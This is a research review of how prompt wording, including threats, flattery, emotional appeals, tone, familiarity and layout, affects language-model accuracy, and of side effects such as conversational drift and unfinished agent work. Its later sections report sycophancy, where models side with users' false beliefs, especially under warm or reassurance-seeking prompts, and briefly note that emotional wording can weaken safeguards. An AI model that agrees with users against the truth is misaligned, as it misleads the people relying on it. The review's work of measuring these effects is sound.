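The threats had no statistically significant benefit over the plain prompt, and the difference in problems found between the trusting and threatening prompts wasn't significant either. With only five runs, though, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

The trusting prompt led to a more thorough search than the plain one, but it also contained a five-step debugging method, so the reason is unclear. WUJI acknowledges this, and that the same person designed the prompt, chose the problems and classified the results. To find out whether trust matters, a researcher could give three agents the same five steps, adding expressions of trust for one and threats for another. If all three did equally well, the more thorough search would be due to the method.

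### Emotional appeals

The idea that emotional language improves a model's work owes much to *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), which introduced EmotionPrompt, a technique that adds emotional sentences to an ordinary prompt. Even in the original results, the choice of sentence mattered a great deal. On one task, the sentences averaged a score of 0.44 and the best one reached 0.53, while combinations of two scored from 0.28 to 0.48. Reporting only the best sentence would make the technique look more dependable than it was.

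More recent tests find smaller effects. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that encouragement written by people raised accuracy on factual questions by 2.2%, the largest change for any emotion. Encouragement written by a language model raised it by only 0.6%, and angry wording made almost no difference.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six standard tests. To express fear, for example, the sentence might say that the user was terrified of making the wrong decision. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 95.0% of school maths problems correctly without such a sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. Stronger wording had little further effect on medical questions, and it didn't seem to matter whether a person or a model had written the sentence.

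The results varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. This may be because a user's mood might affect how a model interprets other people's feelings, but has little to do with arithmetic. All of these tests measure accuracy, so an emotional appeal could still change the tone of a letter or the length of a story. Earlier research on writing found that a direct call for effort improved the results.

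### Why averages hide changes in single answers

A prompt's wording can change many answers without changing average accuracy. If it corrects ten wrong answers out of a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the results have changed.

These changes are most likely on questions where the model's answer is uncertain. Suppose an added sentence raises the log-odds of the right answer by 1 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest. If the model would otherwise be right 50% of the time, it would now be right 73% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second, and the average would still be 50%. If it would otherwise be right 98% of the time, the rates would become 99% and 95%, a difference a user would hardly notice.

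Zhao and colleagues argue that gains and losses of this kind explain why their average effects are small. To show that the differences are useful, they trained a small program to choose one of the six emotions for each question. It usually did modestly better than both the plain question and the average of the six emotions. But the average is easy to beat, since a program that learned to pick the same emotion every time could also do so if that emotion happened to work best on the test. A stronger comparison would use the best single emotion, selected on separate questions.

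Chance can also produce large differences that look like effects of wording. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle with either of two prompts and tries it 20 times with each, the success rates will typically differ by around 16 percentage points. Most of the differences Belotti and colleagues found for a single model on a single task were within 10 points, about what chance would produce.

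Researchers can check whether an apparent gain is real by repeating the test. Weinberger and Hozez at first found that asking for several solutions raised success on hard programming tasks by 4.8 percentage points. When they used one set of runs to identify the hard tasks and another to measure the effect, the gain fell to 0.4 points.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Prompting Science Report 1* that it is hard to know in advance whether a given wording will help or harm on a particular question, even for politeness. So even if wording has a real effect, someone with one important question has no good way to choose between offering a tip, making a threat and asking plainly. A company that runs the same kind of task thousands of times could try several wordings on one set of examples and check the best one on another, but it wouldn't need to know anything about the model's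 preferences to do so.

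## Writing prompts in a form the model favours

Rewording a request can change a model's answers a lot, but there is little evidence that fitting the wording to a particular model improves them. Prompts that work well on one model often help with others too, and a polite or rude tone usually has only a small effect.

These results bear on the argument's third premise, that a user can present the same work in a form the model favours, and on the fourth as it applies to style. Models tend to choose well-written questions over badly written ones, but they don't necessarily answer the well-written ones better.

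### Familiar wording

A model has seen some phrasings far more often in training than others, and may handle the common ones better. Researchers measure how expected a text is by its perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a prompt the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose each word of "Please sort these words" is one token, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. A text in which every word was one of four equally likely options would have the same perplexity. If the last word were instead "vocables", with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would rise to 8.

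In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that prompts with lower perplexity work better. They first searched one model's training text for their prompts, but only 9 of the 108 prompts for one task appeared there word for word. They therefore used perplexity as a stand-in for familiarity. For each task, they wrote a few prompts, paraphrased them automatically until they had around a hundred or more, and tried each on 1,000 examples.

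When the model OPT 175B sorted news articles by topic, accuracy had a correlation of −0.77 with prompt perplexity, so less expected prompts tended to do worse. Across seven classification tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.77 to +0.18. Choosing prompts by low perplexity raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on OPT and 2.3 on another model, Bloom.

Clarity could explain part of this. The prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" led to 40.9% accuracy, and "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" led to 71.2%. The model had to pick from a list of labels, so the better prompt also described the task more exactly. OPT and Bloom are also base models, and familiarity may matter less for assistants because post-training teaches them to follow instructions in many wordings.

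A newer test found larger gains. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite questions in common, simple words and in rare, complex ones. They kept only the versions that three human annotators agreed had the same meaning. On 738 school maths problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 63.6% of the time with the rare wording and 71.5% with the common wording. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 80.5% to 88.8%. On commonsense questions, the gains were only about two percentage points.

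This comparison doesn't include the original wording, so the difference may come from obscure words doing harm rather than common words helping. Both versions also seem to have made the problems harder, since Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, solved 84.9% of problems from the same collection in their original wording (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Same Question, Different Answers*).

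The rare versions were also about two school grades harder to read. Lu and colleagues tried to rule out complexity in a translation test by comparing 144 pairs of sentences with equally deep grammar. The common versions still scored higher, 20.8 against 16.0 on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. But the reference was a translation of the original sentence, so a model that faithfully translated a rare synonym would lose points.

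Lu and colleagues mostly estimated how common a wording is from general word lists, which are the same for every model. Their main advice is therefore to use common words, whatever the model. But they got better translations when they adjusted the estimates with text written by the model itself. This is some evidence that matching the wording to the model helps, although text from another large model might have worked as well.

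Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that models more often solved maths problems that had lower perplexity, but this may be because easier problems use more ordinary language. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes changes to the vocabulary, grammar and other features of prompts for five models on 120 tasks. Some changes improved the results even after controlling for prompt length and closeness to the training data.

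Familiar phrasing has a more direct effect when a multiple-choice test counts the most probable option as the model's answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase the model scored highest. Accuracy on easy science questions rose by about 8% in a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14% in models with 3 and 8 billion. But rewording the correct option this way directly raises its probability, so the gains don't show that the models understood the questions any better.

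### Questions in the model's own words

If familiar wording helps, a model should do well on questions in its own words, much as some judges may favour text that resembles their own. Faghih and colleagues ran experiments that allow a rough check of this. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from four standard tests, removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 mini itself.

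GPT-4.1 mini had no visible advantage over GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. On school maths problems, its average accuracy over all the wordings was 5.3 points lower than on the original questions, compared with drops of 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.9 for GPT-4o. On harder maths problems, GPT-4.1 mini lost 4.4 points, GPT-4.1 lost 3.9 and GPT-4o lost 0.9.

The check has two weaknesses. The models may have seen the original questions in training, which would favour the originals. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 mini for variety in structure and tone, so it might have phrased the questions differently without that instruction.

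Faghih and colleagues also told seven models to paraphrase each question before answering it. The questions were short and factual, and the models could decline to answer. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
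| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers after paraphrasing, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that the method helps models retrieve what they know. For several models, though, the main change was that they attempted more questions and got most of the extra ones wrong. GPT-3.5 gave 3 more right answers per hundred questions and nearly 29 more wrong ones. GPT-4.1 improved slightly, but this could be because of the extra text it wrote before answering. Researchers could test whether its own wording matters by giving it another model's paraphrases.

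### Prompts tuned to one model and used on another

A more direct way to measure fit is to tune one prompt to model A and another to model B, then try both prompts on both models. Let S(A, b) be model A's score with B's prompt, and so on. Then

fit = ½ × [S(A, a) − S(A, b) + S(B, b) − S(B, a)].

This is the average advantage of a model's own prompt over the other model's. Suppose the scores are as follows:

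| | A's prompt | B's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 66% |
| Model B | 60% | 58% |

Model A does 4 points better with its own prompt, but model B does 2 points worse with its own, so the fit (the average gain from using a model's own prompt) is 1 point. A's prompt is better on both models, by an average of 3 points. In this example, most of the difference comes from one prompt being better in general, perhaps because it is clearer.

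Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, carried out a large swap of this kind. They used six prompt-search programs, which try new instructions and examples and keep those that score well. The programs used 559 chess puzzles for the search, and another 559 served as the test. Four of the eight models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%.

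The researchers then took the best prompts for seven of the eight models and tested each one, unchanged, on the other seven models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models, which suggests that it suited Flash Lite in particular. But the prompt tuned to Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method of tuning prompts to DeepSeek itself reached 16.3%.

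A prompt may suit one model best for reasons other than its style. Flash Lite's best prompts were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice. When a search program needed new instructions for any model, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them. The models therefore differed in which content helped them, and none received instructions in its own style.

Smaller studies also give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another fell by an average of 1.4% when models received prompts tuned to other models. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned to DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat. One set tuned to Qwen3.5 9B generally kept its advantage on Gemma 4 12B, while another mostly did worse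 than the untuned prompt.

Prompts developed on one model can also work very well on another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for system prompts that make creative answers more varied. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, prompts found on a much smaller Qwen3 model beat those found on the larger model in both quality and novelty. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the parts one model needed, then gave the shortened versions to other models. Most still worked, as one would expect if a prompt's essential content matters more than its fit to the model.

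The clearest evidence that some prompts suit a particular model comes from text unrelated to the task. Such text can't make a request clearer, so any reliable effect must come from how the model responds to it. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) shows that an automated search can find irrelevant text that changes a model's results on a test. However, the text found for one model, OLMo 3 7B, mostly lost its effect on other models and tests, so a user would have to repeat the search for each new kind of task.

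Some of a tuned prompt's advantage is also luck. Lesort and colleagues used scores on the test puzzles to choose the prompts for their swap, so the gains on the original models are probably somewhat too high.

These searches kept whatever prompts raised the score and did not measure which prompts a model preferred. A model might do best with a prompt it would never choose. A test of the fourth premise would have to let the model choose between two prompts for the same task, then compare its work on both.

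### Politeness and rudeness

Tone is easy to change without changing the task, but studies of its effect have had contradictory results. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness, with the rudest prompt calling the model a "scum bag". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 79.1%, but was almost the same for the rudest prompt (76.5%) and the politest (75.8%).

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were rude. They put 50 multiple-choice questions to the model in five tones, ten times each. Average accuracy rose from 80.8% with very polite wording to 82.2% with neutral wording and 84.8% with very rude wording, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

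The difference is larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 82% over the ten very polite runs and from 82% to 86% over the ten very rude ones. But all the runs used the same 50 questions, so a gap of 4 points amounts to two questions. If a change of wording altered the result on a tenth of questions, at random in either direction, it would typically produce a difference of about 4.5 points with 50 questions and about 1.3 points with 570.

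The advantage of rude prompts largely disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the 50-question test in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite wording and 82.6% with very rude wording, and neutral wording now did worst, at 80.4%. They also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, again ten times each, and added flattery and threats as tones. The table shows average accuracy for five of the seven tones.

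| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

The differences between tones are small for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dobariya and Kumar report that several are statistically significant, but for these two models they calculated significance from the variation between runs, so the results may not hold for other questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with every tone than with the neutral version, which had no added sentence, so an extra sentence of any kind might have helped it.

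The large drops for the two smaller models are harder to dismiss. Flash Lite answered about 59 fewer of the 570 questions correctly with flattery, and GPT-5 nano answered about 64 fewer correctly with threats. But the flattering and threatening texts were several sentences long, while the polite and rude ones were mostly a single sentence, so length or distraction could be part of the cause. A neutral text of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

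In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions on six subjects, ten times in each of three tones (very polite, neutral and very rude). They based their calculations on the variation between questions, which is a better guide to how tone would affect new questions. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by less than two points. Of the 54 comparisons between tones within a single subject, only four were statistically significant, and chance would produce about three. Neutral wording did better in all four, against very rude wording in three and very polite wording in one.

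Tone, like emotional wording, can change results on individual questions far more than the average result. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The largest differences on individual questions were 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other, far more than chance would produce. Across all the questions, the difference was not significant.

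Nearly all of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and Cai and colleagues, like Dobariya and Kumar, told the models to reply with a single letter. The results therefore provide little evidence about longer writing, such as a letter or report, where a model might match the user's tone. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) does report that impolite prompts increased output by about 14 tokens on average.

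### Layout

Formatting can matter more than tone. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Faghih and colleagues, found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points. When Meincke and colleagues removed only the line that told the model how to present its answer, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

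Removing the line mainly affected consistency. It made no significant difference to either model when a question counted as correct if the model got it right in at least 51 of 100 attempts. Someone who asks a question once could still notice the effect, because an inconsistent model is more likely to get that attempt wrong.

A better layout can also raise a score without improving the underlying answer. In the chess experiments, a move in the wrong format counted as a mistake even if it was the right move, so Lesort and colleagues suggest that better formatting instructions alone could improve some models' results. This helps when another program has to read the output, but the gain comes from telling the model which format to use.

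Neither result shows that a prompt should look like the model's own writing. A test could compare the same instructions written as a bulleted list and as a paragraph, on one model that uses many lists and another that uses few.

### Presenting a dull task as a puzzle

Models avoid long, tedious tasks and favour creative ones, so a user might try to make dull work more appealing by presenting it as a puzzle. None of the experiments described so far recast a disliked task in this way and scored the work. The closest is the currency-trading version of the dictator game, where describing the same payoffs differently changed the models' decisions. That result does not show that recasting a task improves the work.

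Data cleaning is a good example, because it is tedious and has right answers. Suppose a user has a table of customers with inconsistent dates and some repeated rows, and considers three ways to ask for help:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Terse | Clean this table. Fix the dates and remove duplicates. |
| Clear | Write every date as year-month-day. The original dates put the day first. Delete a row only if every field matches an earlier row. Leave blank fields blank. |
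| Puzzle | A careless clerk has scrambled this ledger. Can you restore it? Write every date as year-month-day. The original dates put the day first. Delete a row only if every field matches an earlier row. Leave blank fields blank. |

One row has the date 03/04/2026, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. Two other rows have the same customer name but different phone numbers. With the terse request, the model has to guess the date and decide whether the two rows are duplicates. The other requests include rules that settle both questions. If the puzzle version did better than the terse one, the added rules could explain the whole improvement.

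The clear version contains the same rules as the puzzle but is 11 words shorter. A fair test would add a neutral 11-word sentence to the clear version, such as "This table comes from the sales office and lists its customers," and keep the rules in the same order and layout in both.

Clarity is harder to hold constant. The word "scrambled" might suggest that the rows are out of order or that names are matched to the wrong customers, and a model could then rearrange correct data. A researcher could check for this by showing each version to a different group of people and asking them to list the changes they would make. If readers of the puzzle version also planned to reorder the rows, the two versions would describe different tasks.

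The researcher would then need to confirm through pairwise choices that the model prefers the puzzle. Next, the model would clean many different tables with each version. Many tables are better than many runs on one table, for the same reason that 50 questions were too few to settle the effect of tone. The score could be the share of cells that match an answer key, which doesn't require an LLM judge.

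Something other than preference could still explain an improvement. For instance, the story might lead any model to check the table more carefully. The researcher could repeat the test on a second model that prefers the plain version. If the puzzle helped both models equally, preference would be an unlikely explanation. If each model did better with the version it preferred, that would be good evidence for the fourth premise.

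## Side effects of prompting to a model's preferences

Prompts that leave a model free to follow its own interests often lead to aimless conversation or unfinished work. Warm prompts make some models less accurate on some tasks, and flattering prompts tend to lengthen answers without improving them.

The fifth premise of the argument for prompting to a preference is that the gain outweighs such side effects. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers who study side effects don't usually measure which prompts a model prefers. They test features that might appeal to it, such as freedom, praise or emotional language. Models do seem to prefer some of these features. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 preferred tasks that let it choose the subject over prescribed ones, and the models Wang and colleagues tested favoured questions with a distressed tone.

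### What free conversations turn into

A conversation without a set task tends to drift gradually. The best-known case is Anthropic's test of two connected copies of Claude Opus 4, which went from discussing consciousness to themes such as cosmic unity. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, 96 times on average. In one conversation, the copies used the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

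Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly copying an AI image until it becomes a caricature. A small tendency in one reply may grow because the other copy shares it and adds to it. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after 7 replies and 17 times as effusive after 30. Consistent with this explanation, copies free to stop usually did so before the spiritual themes appeared. The extreme endings may therefore depend on forcing the models to continue.

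When Anthropic ran a similar test on later models, again with 200 conversations each, the topics and endings had changed.

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

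Conversations no longer reached the spiritual ending with the 4.5 generation, but they still drifted. Some opened with the copies inventing a small task or question to pursue, but this structure faded within a few turns.

A person's messages might keep a conversation from drifting, but an assigned task doesn't always prevent it. In about 13% of automated tests with specific tasks or roles, Claude models reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. Anthropic also had a simulated user repeatedly send Claude Mythos Preview only "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model typically began a story or another diversion and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Few real users would send such messages, so these results don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use.

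Models from other companies drift too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. They represented each reply as a list of numbers and compared each model's final replies with those of the most similar other model:

separation = (average squared distance to the other model's final replies) / (average squared distance to the centre of its own).

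All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping interpret as evidence that each model has its own typical ending. However, the score can't fall below 1, because the numerator always includes the model's own spread. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence, because they ended in similar places and the models still moved apart when Ko and Geiping didn't assign them opposing sides.

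### Freedom and finished work

Drift is a bigger problem when a user needs something done. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models as agents in public service scenarios. They produced a document in 86.0% of runs when given an explicit task, but with open-ended prompts they produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. When the prompt pointed them to the material without setting a task, the rate was still only 19%.

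The one advantage of freedom was that the agents read the background files more often, in 97% of the open-ended runs but only 50% of the runs with an explicit task. When given an explicit task, they often summarized files they hadn't opened. A user could avoid both problems by asking the agent to read the files and then write the summary. Some of the models were fairly weak, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B, and stronger models may make better use of freedom.

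Even an active agent may do something the user doesn't need. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents without a task built projects, studied themselves or turned to philosophy.

The subject of a prompt matters as well as its openness. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how close models' internal activity stayed to that of their usual assistant character. Requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations kept it close. It moved away when users pressed a model to reflect on its own workings or disclosed emotional vulnerability. Someone who opens a coding session by inviting Claude to discuss its experience, one of Mythos Preview's favourite topics, might make it behave less like an assistant. The paper did not measure whether moving away from the assistant character made the models' work worse.

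### Agreement and accuracy under warm prompts

Models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, so a friendlier prompt might also make them less willing to correct a user. The best-known evidence comes from training rather than prompting. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on warmer versions of replies from 1,617 conversations. The share of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

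They also gave the original versions of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, without any training. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, errors rose by up to 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Overall, the effect was weaker and less consistent than after training.

A broader prompt-only test had mixed results. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 11 sets of tasks. The table compares prompts that asked for warmth throughout with a minimal prompt that asked for direct answers without emotional language.

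| Model | Task | Minimal prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | School maths | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Factual recall | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical reasoning | 43.4% | 21.7% |

Llama's improvement in maths probably has little to do with warmth. The same model did much better on such problems in tests by Faghih and colleagues, so the minimal prompt may have made it less likely to write out its working. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the longer, more detailed warm prompt helped it reason. GPT-4o mini's loss in factual recall could be partly due to scoring, because answers had to match the expected text and chatty replies may be less likely to do so.

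Prompting for warmth does less harm when the warmth is selective. A prompt that asked GPT-4o mini for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones lowered its maths score by no more than 1.1 points and gave it the best factual recall of all eight prompts. But even with the best prompt for reducing agreement, GPT-4o mini sided with the user in 89.0% of the sycophancy tests, and Llama in 77.2%. A warm prompt therefore can't explain most of their agreement.

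Users can also add emotion to their own messages. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on unsupported statements and on forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers added an emotional sentence to each item and recorded whether the model sided with the user. The table shows how much more or less often the models did so than with a neutral message, in percentage points, on a subset of the items.

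| Added sentence | Unsupported statements | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 | +15.3 |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| Asks for independent judgment | −19.6 | −4.2 |

Asking for reassurance clearly made models more agreeable, but the wording was close to an instruction. One version told the model that the user really needed to hear that they weren't in the wrong. Adding distress, which is closer to a pure change of tone, doesn't seem to make models much more agreeable, even though they may prefer distressed questions.

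The evidence against cheerful wording is weaker. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, GPT-4o mini gave feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, then judged whether its feedback was more positive with an emotional sentence in the prompt. It judged its maths feedback more positive in 73% of comparisons when a model had written the encouragement, but in 48% when people had written it. For poems, the figure with encouragement written by people was 39%, so the effect isn't consistent. More positive feedback isn't necessarily false, and the researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

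A long history of conversations with a user may increase sycophancy more than one warm sentence does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that giving a model its past conversations with a user often made it more sycophantic. Those conversations contain much more than warmth, including the user's opinions, so this result doesn't show that friendly prompts caused the increase.

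Emotional or persuasive wording can also weaken a model's safeguards, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that models they trained to be warmer refused harmful requests about as often as before.

### Longer answers and borrowed style

Flattery can make an answer more expensive without making it more accurate. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used 570 multiple-choice questions with seven tones, each expressed in wording of similar length. Unlike in their earlier tests, they told the models to write out their reasoning.

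| Model | Neutral | Flattering | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 270 tokens, 87.8% right | 291 tokens, 88.6% right | +8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1,216 tokens, 86.4% right | 1,373 tokens, 86.3% right | +13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 800 tokens, 90.1% right | 928 tokens, 89.2% right | +16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,222 tokens, 88.3% right | 1,943 tokens, 86.8% right | +59% |

However, the neutral version is a poor baseline because its request for "the single letter" of the correct option encourages a short answer. The flattering version had no such request, so some of the extra length may come from that difference rather than from flattery. The threatening version didn't mention a single letter either, but it included a demand for an instant answer. Flattery led to longer answers than threats in three of the four models, but slightly shorter ones in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

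The experiment also suggests that flattery's effect on accuracy depends on the form of the answer. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's accuracy by 1.4 points here, but by far more in the earlier test, where the model had to reply with one letter. The flattering text was also shorter this time, which may have contributed to the smaller drop.

A prompt's style can carry over into the answer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had models continue existing dialogues and found that they moved towards the style of those dialogues. A model can pick up some features of a prompt's style while keeping many of its own, so this result is compatible with the finding that a model's habits persist when it is asked to write differently.

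Ko and Geiping found a similar effect when they paired different models. GPT-4.1 nano's final replies moved about two-thirds of the way from its usual ending towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku's moved about a quarter of the way. Models paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and models paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering. A user who praises a model might get more praise in return, but this is an inference from conversations between models.

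For some tasks, it does no harm if the model picks up the style of the prompt. If a user presents data cleaning as a puzzle about a careless clerk, the cleaned table leaves little room for playful language. But if the user also wants a note explaining the changes to a client, the story could affect the note's tone. Asking for the note separately and in plain language might avoid this, but no experiment described here tests that approach.

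### Less variety when many people write to the same taste

A prompt that suits one user could have a drawback when thousands of people use similar ones, because their writing could become more alike. Suppose we score the formality of each person's writing, and the model moves every text 30% of the way towards its own level. The difference in formality between any two people's texts would shrink by 30%, even if each person were happy with the result.

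*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in model outputs, describes convergence within one model, between models and among people who write with the help of models. It cites a comparison in which each additional essay added less variety than the one before, and this decline was faster for model-written essays than for human ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike.

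This convergence doesn't have to affect everything people produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined real submissions in a setting with leaderboards and rapid feedback. The submissions became more alike in syntax, but with no comparable loss of variety in meaning. The setting probably helped, because competitors have more reason to look for different ideas than people writing routine letters do.

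These results concern the use of language models in general. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* found no earlier study of how prompting strategies affect the loss of variety, so it is still an inference that writing to a model's taste reduces variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a formal model to show how variety could fall when writers repeatedly adapt to one shared system, but this result is theoretical. Some system prompts, however, make creative answers more varied.

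### Effects on the user

A chatbot that agrees with people more could also affect them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one prompted to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

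The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's initial leaning, and the extra prompt increased this gap to 59 points. Yet the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

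Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This suggests that more agreement doesn't always keep people talking, though users may still like the amount of agreement in ordinary chatbots. The researchers told the chatbot to be sycophantic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user's own friendly wording makes a chatbot slightly more agreeable.

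Prompts that invite a model to discuss its favourite subjects could plausibly lead to longer sessions or stronger attachment, but none of the studies described here links such prompts to either outcome.

### Whether tone is the cause, and a plainer alternative

Some of these side effects may come from any change to a model or its prompt, rather than from warmth specifically. Shi and colleagues trained models on nearly 16,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations without making the replies warmer. Llama's maths score still fell by 14 points, while training on warm versions of the same replies raised it by 2. They conclude that much of the damage comes from training on conversations that don't resemble the tests.

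Ibrahim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different control. When they trained two models on the same conversations as before, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Neither control fully isolates the effect of warmth. A cold, direct style might itself help a model answer factual questions, and Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, so their unrelated training had more chance to do damage. Prompting can't cause this kind of damage because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

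For prompting, the closest parallel is the effect of giving a model a character. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 opinions, with questions such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, but the average character agreed less than the model did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B's score, where 1 means complete agreement, fell from 0.36 with no character to an average of 0.05 with one. Comparing an agreeable character only with a disagreeable one would make the agreeable character look harmful, even if it improved on the default.

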